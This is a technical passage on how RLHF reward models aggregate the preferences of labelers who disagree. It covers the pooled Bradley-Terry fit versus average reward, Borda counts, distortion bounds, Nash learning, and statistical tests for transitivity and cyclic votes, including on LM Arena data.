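Suppose labeler 1 gives response A a reward of 5 and response B a reward of 3, while labeler 2 gives them 1 and 2. The max-min rule, which scores a response by the lowest reward any labeler gives it, picks B. The Nash rule, which multiplies the rewards, also picks B, by 6 to 5. Adding 5 to both of labeler 2's rewards changes none of that labeler's votes, but A now has rewards of 5 and 6, B has 3 and 7, and both rules switch to A. The sum of the rewards favors A by 1 in both cases.

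For the general proof, let f be the rule that turns the list of all labelers' rewards for a response into one number. Shirali and colleagues take the requirement to mean that the difference in f between two responses depends only on d, the list of labelers' reward gaps, so it can be written ψ(d). If the gaps are d between a first and second response and e between the second and a third, they are d + e between the first and third. So ψ(d + e) = ψ(d) + ψ(e), and the only well-behaved functions that satisfy this are weighted sums. An increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, would also keep the ranking fixed, but it gives the same ranking as the sum.

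The proof assumes that f is continuous or monotone and that rewards can take any value in some interval. It also assumes that every labeler turns reward gaps into votes through the same known curve. This last assumption is the most doubtful because it fixes the unit of reward.

### Comparable units

Averaging assumes that one point of reward means the same for every labeler. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point gap between two responses means that a labeler picks the one they score higher 73% of the time. The gap therefore measures how consistently a labeler chooses, and a more consistent labeler doesn't necessarily care more about the difference.

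For example, suppose a careful labeler with a multiplier of 2 prefers A by 1, and a careless labeler with a multiplier of 0.5 prefers B by 1.5. Their average reward favors B by 0.25. But they vote as if the first preferred A by 2 and the second preferred B by 0.75, so the average we could estimate from their votes favors A by about 0.63. Confusing noise with scale does little harm when labelers share a ranking, but here it reverses the ranking. If we treated scales as unknowable, just like offsets, a weighted sum would give a fixed ranking only if it counted a single labeler.

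Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, justify the average with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society all choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't supply common units for measuring different people's utilities.

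Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of target as partly political, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The pooled fit follows the majority, but average reward would favor mentioning the grants because the minority loses far more from the omission than the majority gains. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn, however, that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

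### Deviations with the same pattern for every response

Labeler i's reward for response A is r̄(A) + εᵢ(A), where r̄(A) is the average reward across labelers and εᵢ(A) is labeler i's deviation from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit ranks responses by average reward if these deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses. Independent means that a labeler's deviation on one response doesn't help predict their deviation on another, and identically distributed means that every response divides labelers to the same degree. The theorem also requires a technical condition ensuring that even a small lead in average reward changes some votes.

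This is because the difference between two deviations then has the same distribution for every pair of responses. The pool therefore has a common link, applied to the gap in average reward instead of a shared reward gap. As a result, the Borda count ranks responses correctly, as it does when labelers differ only in noise.

This link generally isn't logistic, so the order is right but the gaps may be wrong. If deviations are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and labelers always pick the response they value more, an average gap of 1 gives a pooled rate of 76.0% and log odds of 1.15. A gap of 4 gives 99.8% and log odds of 6.06. Large gaps therefore come out too large, whereas mixing careful and careless labelers made them too small.

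This argument holds without independence, as long as the difference between the deviations on two responses has the same distribution for every pair of responses. For example, a labeler who is equally generous to every response deviates by the same amount on all of them, and that offset cancels when two responses are compared.

Even this weaker condition fails when labelers have steady tastes. A labeler who likes brevity rates short responses higher than the average labeler does and long ones lower, so labelers disagree more about a short response versus a long one than about two short ones. Suppose A and C are short, B is long, and the average rewards of A, B and C are 1, 1.2 and 0. Half the labelers add 1 to short responses and subtract 1 from long ones, and the other half do the reverse. Every response then has deviations of +1 and −1 equally often, so the deviations are identically distributed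 but not independent.

If these labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, A beats C 73.1% of the time, B beats C 63.5%, and B beats A 52.1%. B's average lead over C is larger than A's, but B beats C less often because some labelers dislike B's length. A's win rate averages 60.5% across its two opponents and B's averages 57.8%, so the pooled fit ranks A first, even though B has the higher average reward and beats A more often than not.

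The theorem fits quirks in how a labeler reacts to a single response, such as dislike of a particular joke, but not lasting preferences about length, tone or politics, which are the differences that usually worry people about pooling.

### Responses that divide labelers unequally

Independent deviations also lead to a wrong ranking if some responses are more divisive than others. In the table below, deviations are independent and normally distributed, and labelers always choose the response they value more.

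| Response | Average reward | Standard deviation across labelers | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

A beats B 50.8% of the time and C 57.9% of the time, while B beats C almost always. In each pair, most labelers prefer the response with the higher average, but the pooled fit ranks B first. Labelers disagree so much about A that its win rate stays close to 50% against any other response. A's average would have to rise to about 2.8, three times B's, before the pooled fit ranked it first. Disagreement also helps a response with a low average, because it raises that response's win rates toward 50%.

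In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of labelers give short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, another third give them 4, 1 and 0, and the rest give them 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries both have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. The pooled reward model still ranks medium first, because labelers prefer medium to each of the others 50.3% of the time.

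### Equally strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if labelers always choose the response they value more, a response's Borda count is the average of its percentiles within each labeler's own rewards. A percentile doesn't record how far a response is ahead of the next one, so very high and very low rewards count for less than they would in an average of the rewards.

Ranking responses by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average reward if every labeler's rewards are evenly spaced with the same step. Suppose each labeler gives four responses rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in any order. A response's percentile is then a straight-line function of its reward, with the same slope for every labeler, so gaps in Borda count are proportional to gaps in average reward. This holds even if labelers disagree completely about which response is best. As with Gorman's consumers,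 the labelers' lines can have different intercepts but must have the same slope.

Aouad and colleagues analyze Bradley-Terry votes when each labeler i's reward is a sum of a response's features, such as length and politeness, weighted by a vector tᵢ. If feature differences between the compared responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit's weights are proportional to the average of vᵢtᵢ across labelers, where vᵢ is the mean of σ(gap)(1 − σ(gap)) over labeler i's reward gaps. vᵢ is largest for labelers whose votes are close to coin flips and smallest for those whose votes are nearly certain.

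In this setting, vᵢ depends only on how large a labeler's gaps typically are. If all labelers have equally large gaps, they all have the same vᵢ, and the pooled fit recovers the average weights up to a positive factor. The fit then meets both the gap standard and the order standard, however much the labelers' tastes differ.

The pooled fit gives labelers with stronger preferences too little influence. A labeler whose gaps have a standard deviation of 5 has only 1.8 times as much influence as one whose gaps have a standard deviation of 1, although the average would give the first labeler 5 times as much. As the standard deviation grows further, a labeler's influence levels off at about 1.9 times that of the labeler with a standard deviation of 1. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that the fit ignores the most decided labelers in the limit because vᵢ shrinks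 to zero. The weights that vᵢ multiplies grow just as fast as vᵢ shrinks.

### How the mix of comparisons changes the ranking

The Borda count depends on how often each alternative appears in the data, as well as on which alternatives are included. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the labelers give responses A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average, at 5, followed by A at 4.5 and C at 4. If A and B appear equally often, the pooled fit ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but at 4% it ranks A first, even with unlimited data.

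The ranking is this sensitive because A and B almost tie. B beats A 50.2% of the time, but A beats C 57.5% of the time and B beats C only 52.0%. A few more comparisons with C are therefore enough to put A ahead. The ranking also depends on the amount of noise. If developers sample all three responses equally often, A ranks first, but halving every labeler's multiplier puts B first again.

Shirali and colleagues looked for these effects in Pew Research Center surveys. They treated Republicans, Democrats and everyone else as three types of labeler and estimated each type's rewards from the share of its members who chose each answer. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. The Borda count ranked the answer next to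 it on the scale first, although each group ranked that answer second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling between answers changed which one the Borda count ranked first.

Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, a different sampling mix could change the Borda ranking in 306 and the top answer in 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling was enough. But the Borda and average rankings agreed on most questions, which Shirali and colleagues think may be because the groups often answered similarly. Treating a whole party as one type hides disagreement within it. People may also differ more or less about chatbot responses than about survey answers.

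### What anonymous votes can't reveal

No fitting method can always recover the average ranking from anonymous votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone gives response A a reward of 0. In the first, half the people give B a reward of 3 and half give it −1, so B's average is 1. In the second, half give B a reward of 1 and half give it −3, so its average is −1. If people always choose the response they value more, both populations split 50-50. Any method must therefore produce the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong for one of them.

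This proof uses votes without noise. Noisy votes contain some information about how strong preferences are, but Shirali and colleagues show that it isn't enough. In their earlier example, where one labeler in ten finds B offensive, the votes look exactly as they would if everyone slightly preferred B.

Their general proof dilutes a population with indifferent people. If we multiply everyone's rewards by 100 in any population, then add indifferent people until the original members make up 1% of the total, the average reward stays the same but 99% of the votes become coin flips. Larger factors bring the votes as close to coin flips as we like, so no fixed number of votes is enough to find the average ranking in every population.

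A method can still succeed if labelers' tastes have some known structure. Aouad and colleagues assume symmetry, meaning that for every pattern of deviations from the average, the opposite pattern is equally common. If two responses have the same average reward, deviations favor each equally often, so the votes split evenly. If one response has a higher average reward, the majority votes for it.

The labelers with opposite tastes in length satisfy this condition, and most of them preferred B to A, but the pooled fit still ranked A first. Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which looks for the reward function whose rankings agree with as many individual votes as possible, regardless of the size of the gaps. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard, so they use a smooth approximation.

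A test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people based on real survey respondents. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot response to another on 43,834 pairs. The ordinary pooled fit disagreed with the average reward on about 13% of the pairs and the sign estimator on less than 8%, even though the simulated tastes weren't forced to be symmetric. It is unclear how closely a language model's estimates match the spread of real opinions. Symmetry fails when a minority has strong preferences and the majority has weak opposing ones, as in the Pell Grant example.

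### What several votes from one person add

Knowing that two votes came from the same person makes it possible to measure disagreement. Suppose half the labelers prefer B to A by 2 and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, but B gets 69.0% of the votes, so the ordinary fit gives a gap of 0.80. If everyone voted twice on this pair, independently, 51.3% would choose B both times. If everyone had the same gap of 0.80, only 47.7% would (69.0% squared).

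The difference, about 3.6 percentage points, is the variance across labelers in the probability of choosing B. Shirali and colleagues divide it by the square of the logistic curve's slope, σ′(g)², to get an estimate V of the variance in reward gaps. With g for the average gap, the pooled choice rate is then approximately

σ(g) + ½σ″(g)V,

where σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Setting this expression equal to 69.0% and solving for g gives 1.01, which is very close to the true average of 1.

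The correction is an approximation that works when disagreement is moderate. If half the labelers prefer B by 4 instead of 2, no value of g solves the equation. People asked the same question twice would also tend to remember their first vote, so Shirali and colleagues instead use pairs of different comparisons by the same person. They train a model on these pairs to estimate how likely a person is to make any two choices together. They also prove that a broad class of standard estimators can't recover the variance from anonymous votes.

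If one labeler of every type votes on each pair, developers can recover the average reward gap exactly by keeping only the unanimous votes. The odds that all n labelers choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of their individual odds. Each labeler's odds are e raised to their reward gap, so the product is e raised to the sum of the gaps, which is n times the average gap.

This wastes a lot of data. With nine labelers who prefer B by 0.5 and one who prefers A by 10.5, unanimous votes favor A by about 400 to 1, but all ten labelers agree only about once in 6,400 rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of labeler, any loss function that leads to the right policy and depends on the responses only through the policy must discard the votes on which types disagree. Developers can instead fit a separate reward model for each type and average them, which uses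 all the votes but requires training and storing several models.

Shirali and colleagues also simulated three types of labeler with conflicting tastes in length, using real chatbot conversations. An ordinary pooled reward model still agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, not far below the 93.9% for one trained on unanimous votes.

Rankings are another source of linked votes, since a ranking of three responses contains three comparisons by one person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of labeler requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise votes aren't enough.

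### The worst-case loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average reward a method can lose when it sees only comparisons. They assume that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average reward divided by the average reward that the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is worst. If each person votes once and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

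(R/2) × (1 + e^(−R)) / (1 − e^(−R)).

For example, let R be 10. Suppose 1% of labelers give response A a reward of 10 and everything else 0, while the other 99% give A a reward of 0 and everything else about 0.02. The few strong preferences for A cancel the many weak preferences against it, so every pair splits 50-50. A has an average reward of 0.1, five times that of any other response, but a method can't learn this from the votes. With many responses, it can do little better than pick one at random, so its average reward is about a fifth of the best possible.

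The formula divides the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of 0 by the slope of a straight line from that point to the curve at a gap of R. If the curve were straight, the ratio would be 1 and the average reward gap could be calculated from pooled votes. Gölz and colleagues prove that always choosing the response with the highest Borda count, as the pooled fit does, has a distortion of at most the square of this ratio.

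| Largest possible reward, R | Distortion that no method can avoid | Upper bound for the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true figure for the pooled fit lies between the last two columns. For large R it is at least about R, twice the unavoidable loss. Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It searches for a policy whose responses win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any other permitted policy.

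These bounds apply when the policy can move any distance from its starting point. With a limit on that distance, the distortion of the pooled fit can grow exponentially with R, while Nash learning keeps the same bound. In Gölz and colleagues' example, almost all comparisons involve a popular response C that the starting model hardly ever produces. The fit is accurate for comparisons with C but gets the order of A and B wrong, and the policy can only choose between A and B. The example requires a large mismatch between the responses that developers compare and those that the model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the two match.

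The bounds depend on a stronger assumption than the average ranking does. Adding a constant to one labeler's rewards never changes which response has the highest average, but it changes the ratio of two averages. Distortion is therefore meaningful only if a reward of 0 means the same for everyone, which comparisons can't establish. A single ratio also doesn't show who bears the loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the loss to particular participants and groups.

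The loss can be much smaller when people agree about what is best. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove that a policy loses almost nothing within a group if no other permitted policy beats it there and nearly all members share a favorite response that the policy is free to choose. The members can disagree about every other response. To provide this guarantee for many overlapping groups at once, Brodkey and colleagues developed a version of Nash learning that can give different groups different responses.

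One test used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated vote per person for training and separate ratings to measure the result. With ordinary Nash learning, which uses one policy for everyone, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28. When the policy could differ between groups, it averaged 1.08.

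## Tests that need only pooled comparisons

Many preference datasets record which response won each comparison but not who judged it. Developers can still use them to test assumptions about labelers, because each assumption limits which pooled choice rates can occur. The table gives these limits for data in which randomly drawn labelers judge every pair.

| Assumption about labelers | What the pooled rates must satisfy |
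|---|---|
| All have the same reward gaps and follow the Bradley-Terry model | Log odds sum to zero around every loop of responses |
| They share a ranking and their noise is unrelated to the pair, or their deviations from the average reward have the same pattern for every pair | Strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates |
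| They share a ranking but their noise depends on the pair, or their tastes are symmetric around the average | Weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C at least half the time |

Rates that satisfy the condition in one row also satisfy the conditions in the rows below it. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) gives this ordering and includes moderate transitivity between the strong and weak forms.

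Both assumptions in the second row produce a common link. With three responses, a common link implies essentially only strong stochastic transitivity. With four or more, it also restricts how the rates on different pairs compare, and the four cars violated this restriction. Pooled rates can't distinguish the two assumptions, so labelers who agree but differ in how careful they are can look the same as labelers with different tastes.

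The earlier labelers with opposite tastes in length violate the strong form but not the weak one. B beat A more than half the time, so under a common link B should have beaten C at least as often as A did, but it beat C less often.

### The cycle test

To test whether a single Bradley-Terry reward could have produced the votes, one measures how far the log odds are from summing to zero around loops:

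1. Estimate the log odds for each pair. If A wins w of n votes, the estimate is log((w + ½)/(n − w + ½)). The halves keep it finite when one response wins every vote.
2. Find the rewards whose gaps come closest to these log odds by least squares, weighting each pair by its share of the votes.
3. Subtract the fitted gaps from the log odds. The remainder is the cyclic part, which no reward can explain. Its weighted sum of squares, divided by the same sum for the original log odds, is the cyclic share.
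4. Fit a Bradley-Terry model, use it to generate artificial votes with the same number on each pair, and calculate their cyclic share. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the fraction of artificial datasets whose cyclic share is at least as large as the real one.

Step 4 is necessary because chance alone makes part of any finite dataset cyclic. In the earlier example with log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2, where the pooled fit ranked B above A, the cyclic share is 31% even without chance variation.

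The test needs more votes when labelers differ less. The standard error of a log odds from n votes is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the choice rate. For the labelers with rewards 0, 4, 4 and 0, 0, 4, the sum around the loop reaches twice its standard error with about 75 votes on each pair. For those with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, it takes about 150,000 votes on each pair.

A test that Kendall and Smith published in 1940 counts the triples in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It misses cases where the majorities are consistent but the sizes of the preference rates are not. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and a cyclic part among four of them. Counting triples detected the cyclic part 8% of the time, and a test using the squared remainder from a least-squares fit detected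 it 82% of the time. The simulated comparisons recorded margins, such as the point difference in a basketball game, so the percentages would differ for votes.

### A cyclic part in LM Arena votes

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing applied the cycle test to votes from LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. The items were language models rather than single responses, so the test checked whether one score per model could explain how often each model beat the others. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models, dropped the 31% that were ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Because 32 scores have only 31 independent differences, the 74 log odds had to satisfy 43 independent loop conditions for one score per model to fit.

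The cyclic share was 4.2%. In 2,000 simulated datasets it averaged 2.5%, and 5% of them exceeded 3.5%. The p-value was 0.008, strong evidence that no single set of scores produced the votes. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the Bradley-Terry fit with a model that gives every pair its own rate had a p-value of 0.007.

But the misfit is small, and chance would produce more than half of the cyclic share. After a rough correction for chance, Xing estimates that the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per vote, which is about the loss from predicting 50% for a pair whose true rate is 52%. No single loop of three models stood out given the number of loops, so the evidence comes from the total.

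The result also depends on how one treats ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06. When Xing also included sparsely compared pairs, the excess became insignificant. With ties left out, the result held for other minimum numbers of votes per pair. The p-value was 0.046 for a minimum of 50 votes and 0.008 for a minimum of 200.

The test doesn't identify the cause of a cyclic part. Xing's theory that people overlook some differences more than others predicts one, but differences in taste can also produce one. So could differences between prompts, even if all voters agreed about every answer, because averaging over prompts distorts the pooled rates in the same way as averaging over labelers. LM Arena also chose which pairs of models to show.

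### How the comparison graph limits a test

A test can assume a curve other than the logistic. In a generalized Thurstone model, the common link can be any increasing curve chosen in advance. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) fit the rewards to half of the votes and use the other half to estimate the squared error of the fitted rates.

Squaring the difference between the observed and fitted rates would overstate the error, because chance also moves the observed rates. Makur and Singh avoid this by expanding the square. With p for the true rate and f for the fitted rate,

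(p − f)² = p² − 2pf + f².

The test estimates p in the middle term with the observed rate, which is unbiased. It estimates p² with the share of all possible pairs of votes in which both votes went to A, since two independent votes both go to A with probability p². It then adds the results over all compared responses and rejects the model if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals in data simulated from the model.

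The power of the test depends on the comparison graph. Suppose there are n responses and k votes on each compared pair. If labelers compare every pair, the smallest typical error in the rates that the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), and no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Increasing the number of responses from 10 to 40 therefore helps as much as collecting four times as many votes on each pair, because the number of loops grows much faster than the number of rewards to fit. If the compared pairs form one large loop, the test is only guaranteed to detect errors on the order of 1/√k, so adding responses brings no guaranteed gain.

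If the comparison graph has no loops, some reward fits the rates exactly, and Singh and Davidov prove that their test then has no power. One example is the earlier chain of three pairs, where mixing careful and careless labelers put B above A. No test can check pairs that nobody compared.

Adding pairs with few votes can weaken a test. In another of Singh and Davidov's simulations, the cyclic part involved only heavily compared pairs. Their test detected it 11% of the time when it used all pairs, but 68% when it used only pairs with at least ten comparisons. This supports setting a minimum number of votes per pair, as Xing did.

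Makur and Singh also tested LM Arena votes, using the logistic and normal curves. They took the models with the most data and repeatedly split the votes at random. For small groups of models, only about 10% of the splits exceeded the rejection threshold, but for 21 models about 60% did. They suggest that a single scale works well for groups of about nine. But a test with more models also has more loops to check, so the smaller groups might fit just as badly without the test detecting it. Makur and Singh kept votes separate by which model's answer came first, so a habit of favoring the first answer would count as evidence against a single scale even if everyone had the same rewards.

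### Differing tastes or hard comparisons

Rejecting the logistic and normal curves doesn't rule out other common links, but a violation of strong stochastic transitivity would rule out every common link. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a 2018 experiment by Clithero, in which 31 people chose between snacks. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, they should therefore have chosen KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time.

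A Bradley-Terry fit to these three rates ranks Fruit Snacks above M&M's, although most people chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks. M&M's lost so heavily to KitKat that its average win rate is 37%, compared with 40% for Fruit Snacks. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on what caused the violation.

One possible cause is that some comparisons are harder than others. Everyone might like KitKat best, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks least, but find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit. Their choices between KitKat and Fruit Snacks would then be closer to coin flips, and the pooled fit would wrongly rank Fruit Snacks above M&M's.

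Differing tastes could produce the same rates. Si gives a population in which everyone has a firm ranking:

- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks.
- 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then Fruit Snacks, then M&M's.

Nobody here finds any comparison hard, and 39% like Fruit Snacks best. Whether M&M's or Fruit Snacks has the higher average reward depends on how strong these preferences are, which the choices don't reveal.

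Si works out which pooled rates each explanation allows. To model hard comparisons, she makes the chance of choosing A over B depend on the difference in their values divided by the difficulty of comparing them, so each pair has its own multiplier. If everyone has the same values and difficulties, the pooled rates must satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. If the explanation is differing tastes, the pooled rates must be a weighted average of individual people's rates, and each person's rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

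With three options, differing tastes can explain the rates exactly when

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

A person with a firm ranking can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or hold the reverse of all three preferences. So one or two of the three preferences hold for each person, and the average number that hold across people lies between 1 and 2. Noisy choosers stay within the same range if their own rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The snack rates sum to 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, so differing tastes are enough to explain them.

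The next table compares the snack rates with three other patterns from Si's paper.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Can hard comparisons alone explain it? | Can differing tastes alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 58% | 61% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Yes | No, the sum is 2.2 |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No, the majorities form a circle | Yes |
| 65% | 65% | 10% | No, the majorities form a circle | No, the sum is 2.2 |

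The last pattern requires both. Si obtains it by averaging two people with different rankings who each find some comparisons harder than others.

Si shows that, with up to six options, any population of people whose choices are noisy but satisfy strong stochastic transitivity has the same pooled rates as some population of people with firm rankings. We therefore can't tell from pooled choices between pairs whether a 60% rate means everyone is unsure or 60% of people are certain.

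### Testing the explanations on two experiments

By chance, observed rates can fall outside the region that differing tastes allow. Si's test measures their distance from the nearest allowed rates, then resamples the data to estimate how large a distance chance would produce. Ordinary resampling can fail when the true rates lie on an edge or corner of the region, so she uses a modified method that still works there. In simulations with 200 people who each answered ten randomly chosen questions, the test rejected about 5% of the time when the true sum was exactly 2 and 95% of the time when it was 2.12.

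The test assumes that people's tastes are unrelated to which pairs they judge. If only people who prefer A to B judged that pair, only people who prefer B to C judged the second, and only people who prefer C to A judged the third, the sum would be 3 even though no comparison was hard.

Si applied the framework to the full snack experiment, in which all 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. She also used a 2018 experiment by Prashnani and colleagues, in which people judged which of two distorted pictures looked more like the original, with 40 answers for each of 4,800 pairs. Prashnani and colleagues had summarized the answers with one similarity score per picture and a logistic curve, much like a pooled reward model. The table shows how many sets of options had rates that each explanation rules out. For comparison, the last two rows give the percentages for rates drawn at random.

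| Data | Neither explanation (strong stochastic transitivity) | Hard comparisons alone | Differing tastes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, sets of three | 41.8% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Snacks, sets of five | 99.0% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Pictures, sets of three | 29.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Pictures, sets of five | 92.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Random rates, sets of three | 75.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Random rates, sets of five | over 99.9% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

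The assumption that people's tastes differ explains more of the real data than the assumption that some comparisons are hard, even though it rules out more of the random data. Si concludes that differing tastes are the better explanation in both experiments. A separate task in the snack experiment, which collected repeated answers from each person, also confirmed that tastes differed.

The percentages for real data include violations that arose by chance. With only 31 votes per pair, most sets of three would have violated strong stochastic transitivity even if people had been indifferent among all the snacks. For the pictures, Si used half of the answers to find sets that differing tastes could not explain and tested those sets on the other half. The test rejected differing tastes for only one of the experiment's 22,400 sets of three and 66 of its 174,720 sets of five. Differing tastes are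 therefore enough to explain nearly all the small sets, but this doesn't show that every comparison was equally easy. Si checked at most five options at a time, and a population that explains all 17 snacks together would have to meet further conditions.

### Passing without a shared reward

Failing one of these tests is evidence against an assumption, but it doesn't identify what went wrong. Passing doesn't show that labelers share a reward. For example, two equal-sized groups with opposite tastes pass every test here, because their combined votes split 50-50 on every pair.

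Pooled comparisons can also hide disagreement between groups of unequal size. Suppose 60% of labelers assign rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C, and 40% assign 0, 1 and 2. Then A beats B 54.6% of the time, B beats C 54.6% of the time, and A beats C 57.6% of the time. These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The log odds don't quite sum to zero around the loop, but it would take about 12,000 votes on each pair for the discrepancy to reach twice its standard error. With fewer votes, the data would look as if all labelers shared the same weak preferences, although 40% of them have the opposite ranking.

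A test may also fail to reject because there are too few votes. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails and rejects this only if the votes on every set of three items are far enough from any violation. With three responses, if the better one in each pair wins 65% of the observed votes, passing at the 5% level takes about 47 votes per pair. If it wins 55%, passing takes more than 400. The test requires the same number of votes on every pair, and Toyoda leaves a version for strong stochastic transitivity to future work. Passing either version would still not establish a shared reward, since the population divided 60-40 satisfies both weak and strong stochastic transitivity.

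### Prompts with only one pair

These tests need loops, and typical reward-model data have none, because most responses appear in just one comparison. In LM Arena, by contrast, Sun and colleagues count 130 models, which average more than 26,000 comparisons each. The dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) has judgments from three to five annotators on each prompt, but they all compare the same two responses, so the repeated judgments show how much annotators agree without creating a loop.

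To test a pooled reward model this way, developers have to collect votes on every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. They don't need many votes on any one prompt. Makur and Singh prove that their detection guarantee also holds when the comparison graph is disconnected, so one test could combine many prompts, each with its own loop of comparisons.

Asking each labeler to rank three responses also produces loops, but it makes Si's check useless because each ranking is necessarily consistent, so the pooled rates always sum to between 1 and 2. Such data can still fail the cycle test if the simulated datasets are made of whole rankings instead of separate votes.

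## Tests that use labeler identities

A record of who cast each vote makes disagreement much easier to detect. In the population divided 60-40 between opposite rankings, detecting a discrepancy in the pooled votes took about 12,000 votes on each pair. If the data also recorded each voter's group, about 30 votes on each pair would usually be enough to show that the groups want different things. Identities also help distinguish labelers with different tastes from labelers who are only noisier, which is often impossible with pooled votes alone.

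### Three nested models

Suppose that labelers in three groups, such as the staff of three annotation companies, have all compared the same ten responses to a prompt. We can fit three models to their votes:

- The identical-groups model gives every group the same rewards and the same noise level. It is the ordinary pooled reward model.
- The noise model gives every group the same rewards, but each group has its own positive multiplier on the reward gaps.
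- The separate-rewards model gives each group its own rewards.

| Model | What the fit can adjust | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Identical groups | 9 reward gaps | 9 |
| Noise | 9 reward gaps and 2 multipliers | 11 |
| Separate rewards | 9 reward gaps for each of 3 groups | 27 |

Ten responses have nine adjustable reward gaps because we can set one reward to zero. The noise model has two adjustable multipliers because we can set one group's multiplier to 1 and measure the others against it. The separate-rewards model needs no multipliers because a noisier group gets smaller gaps.

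The models are nested: each is a special case of the next. The noise model becomes the identical-groups model when all multipliers equal 1, and the separate-rewards model becomes the noise model when the groups' gaps are proportional. A larger model therefore always fits at least as well, and a likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the smaller model is true and there are many votes, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution whose average equals the number of extra parameters in the larger model (the degrees of freedom).

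The noise model has 2 more parameters than the model with identical groups, so a test statistic above 5.99 rejects identical groups at the 5% level. The model with separate rewards has 16 more parameters than the noise model, so a statistic above 26.3 rejects the noise model at the same level. The same tests work for individual labelers if each has cast enough votes, and Jin and colleagues fitted the noise model with a multiplier for each labeler.

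The test of the noise model against separate rewards has (G − 1)(n − 2) degrees of freedom for G groups and n responses, so with two responses it has none and cannot distinguish the models. If one group prefers A to B 80% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, a difference in noise explains the rates as well as a difference in taste. Most reward-model data have only one pair per prompt, so developers would have to combine prompts to run the test. With 100 such prompts and three groups, the noise model has 102 parameters and the separate-rewards model has 300. The combined test assumes that each group is equally noisy on every prompt, so it could reject the noise model merely because one group knows more about medicine and another more about code.

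All three models assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds within each group. To check this, one can fit a model that gives every group its own choice rate on each of the 45 pairs, which takes 135 parameters, and compare it with the separate-rewards model. Makur and Singh's test for pooled votes also works on one group at a time. If the Bradley-Terry model fails within a group, that group may contain people with different tastes.

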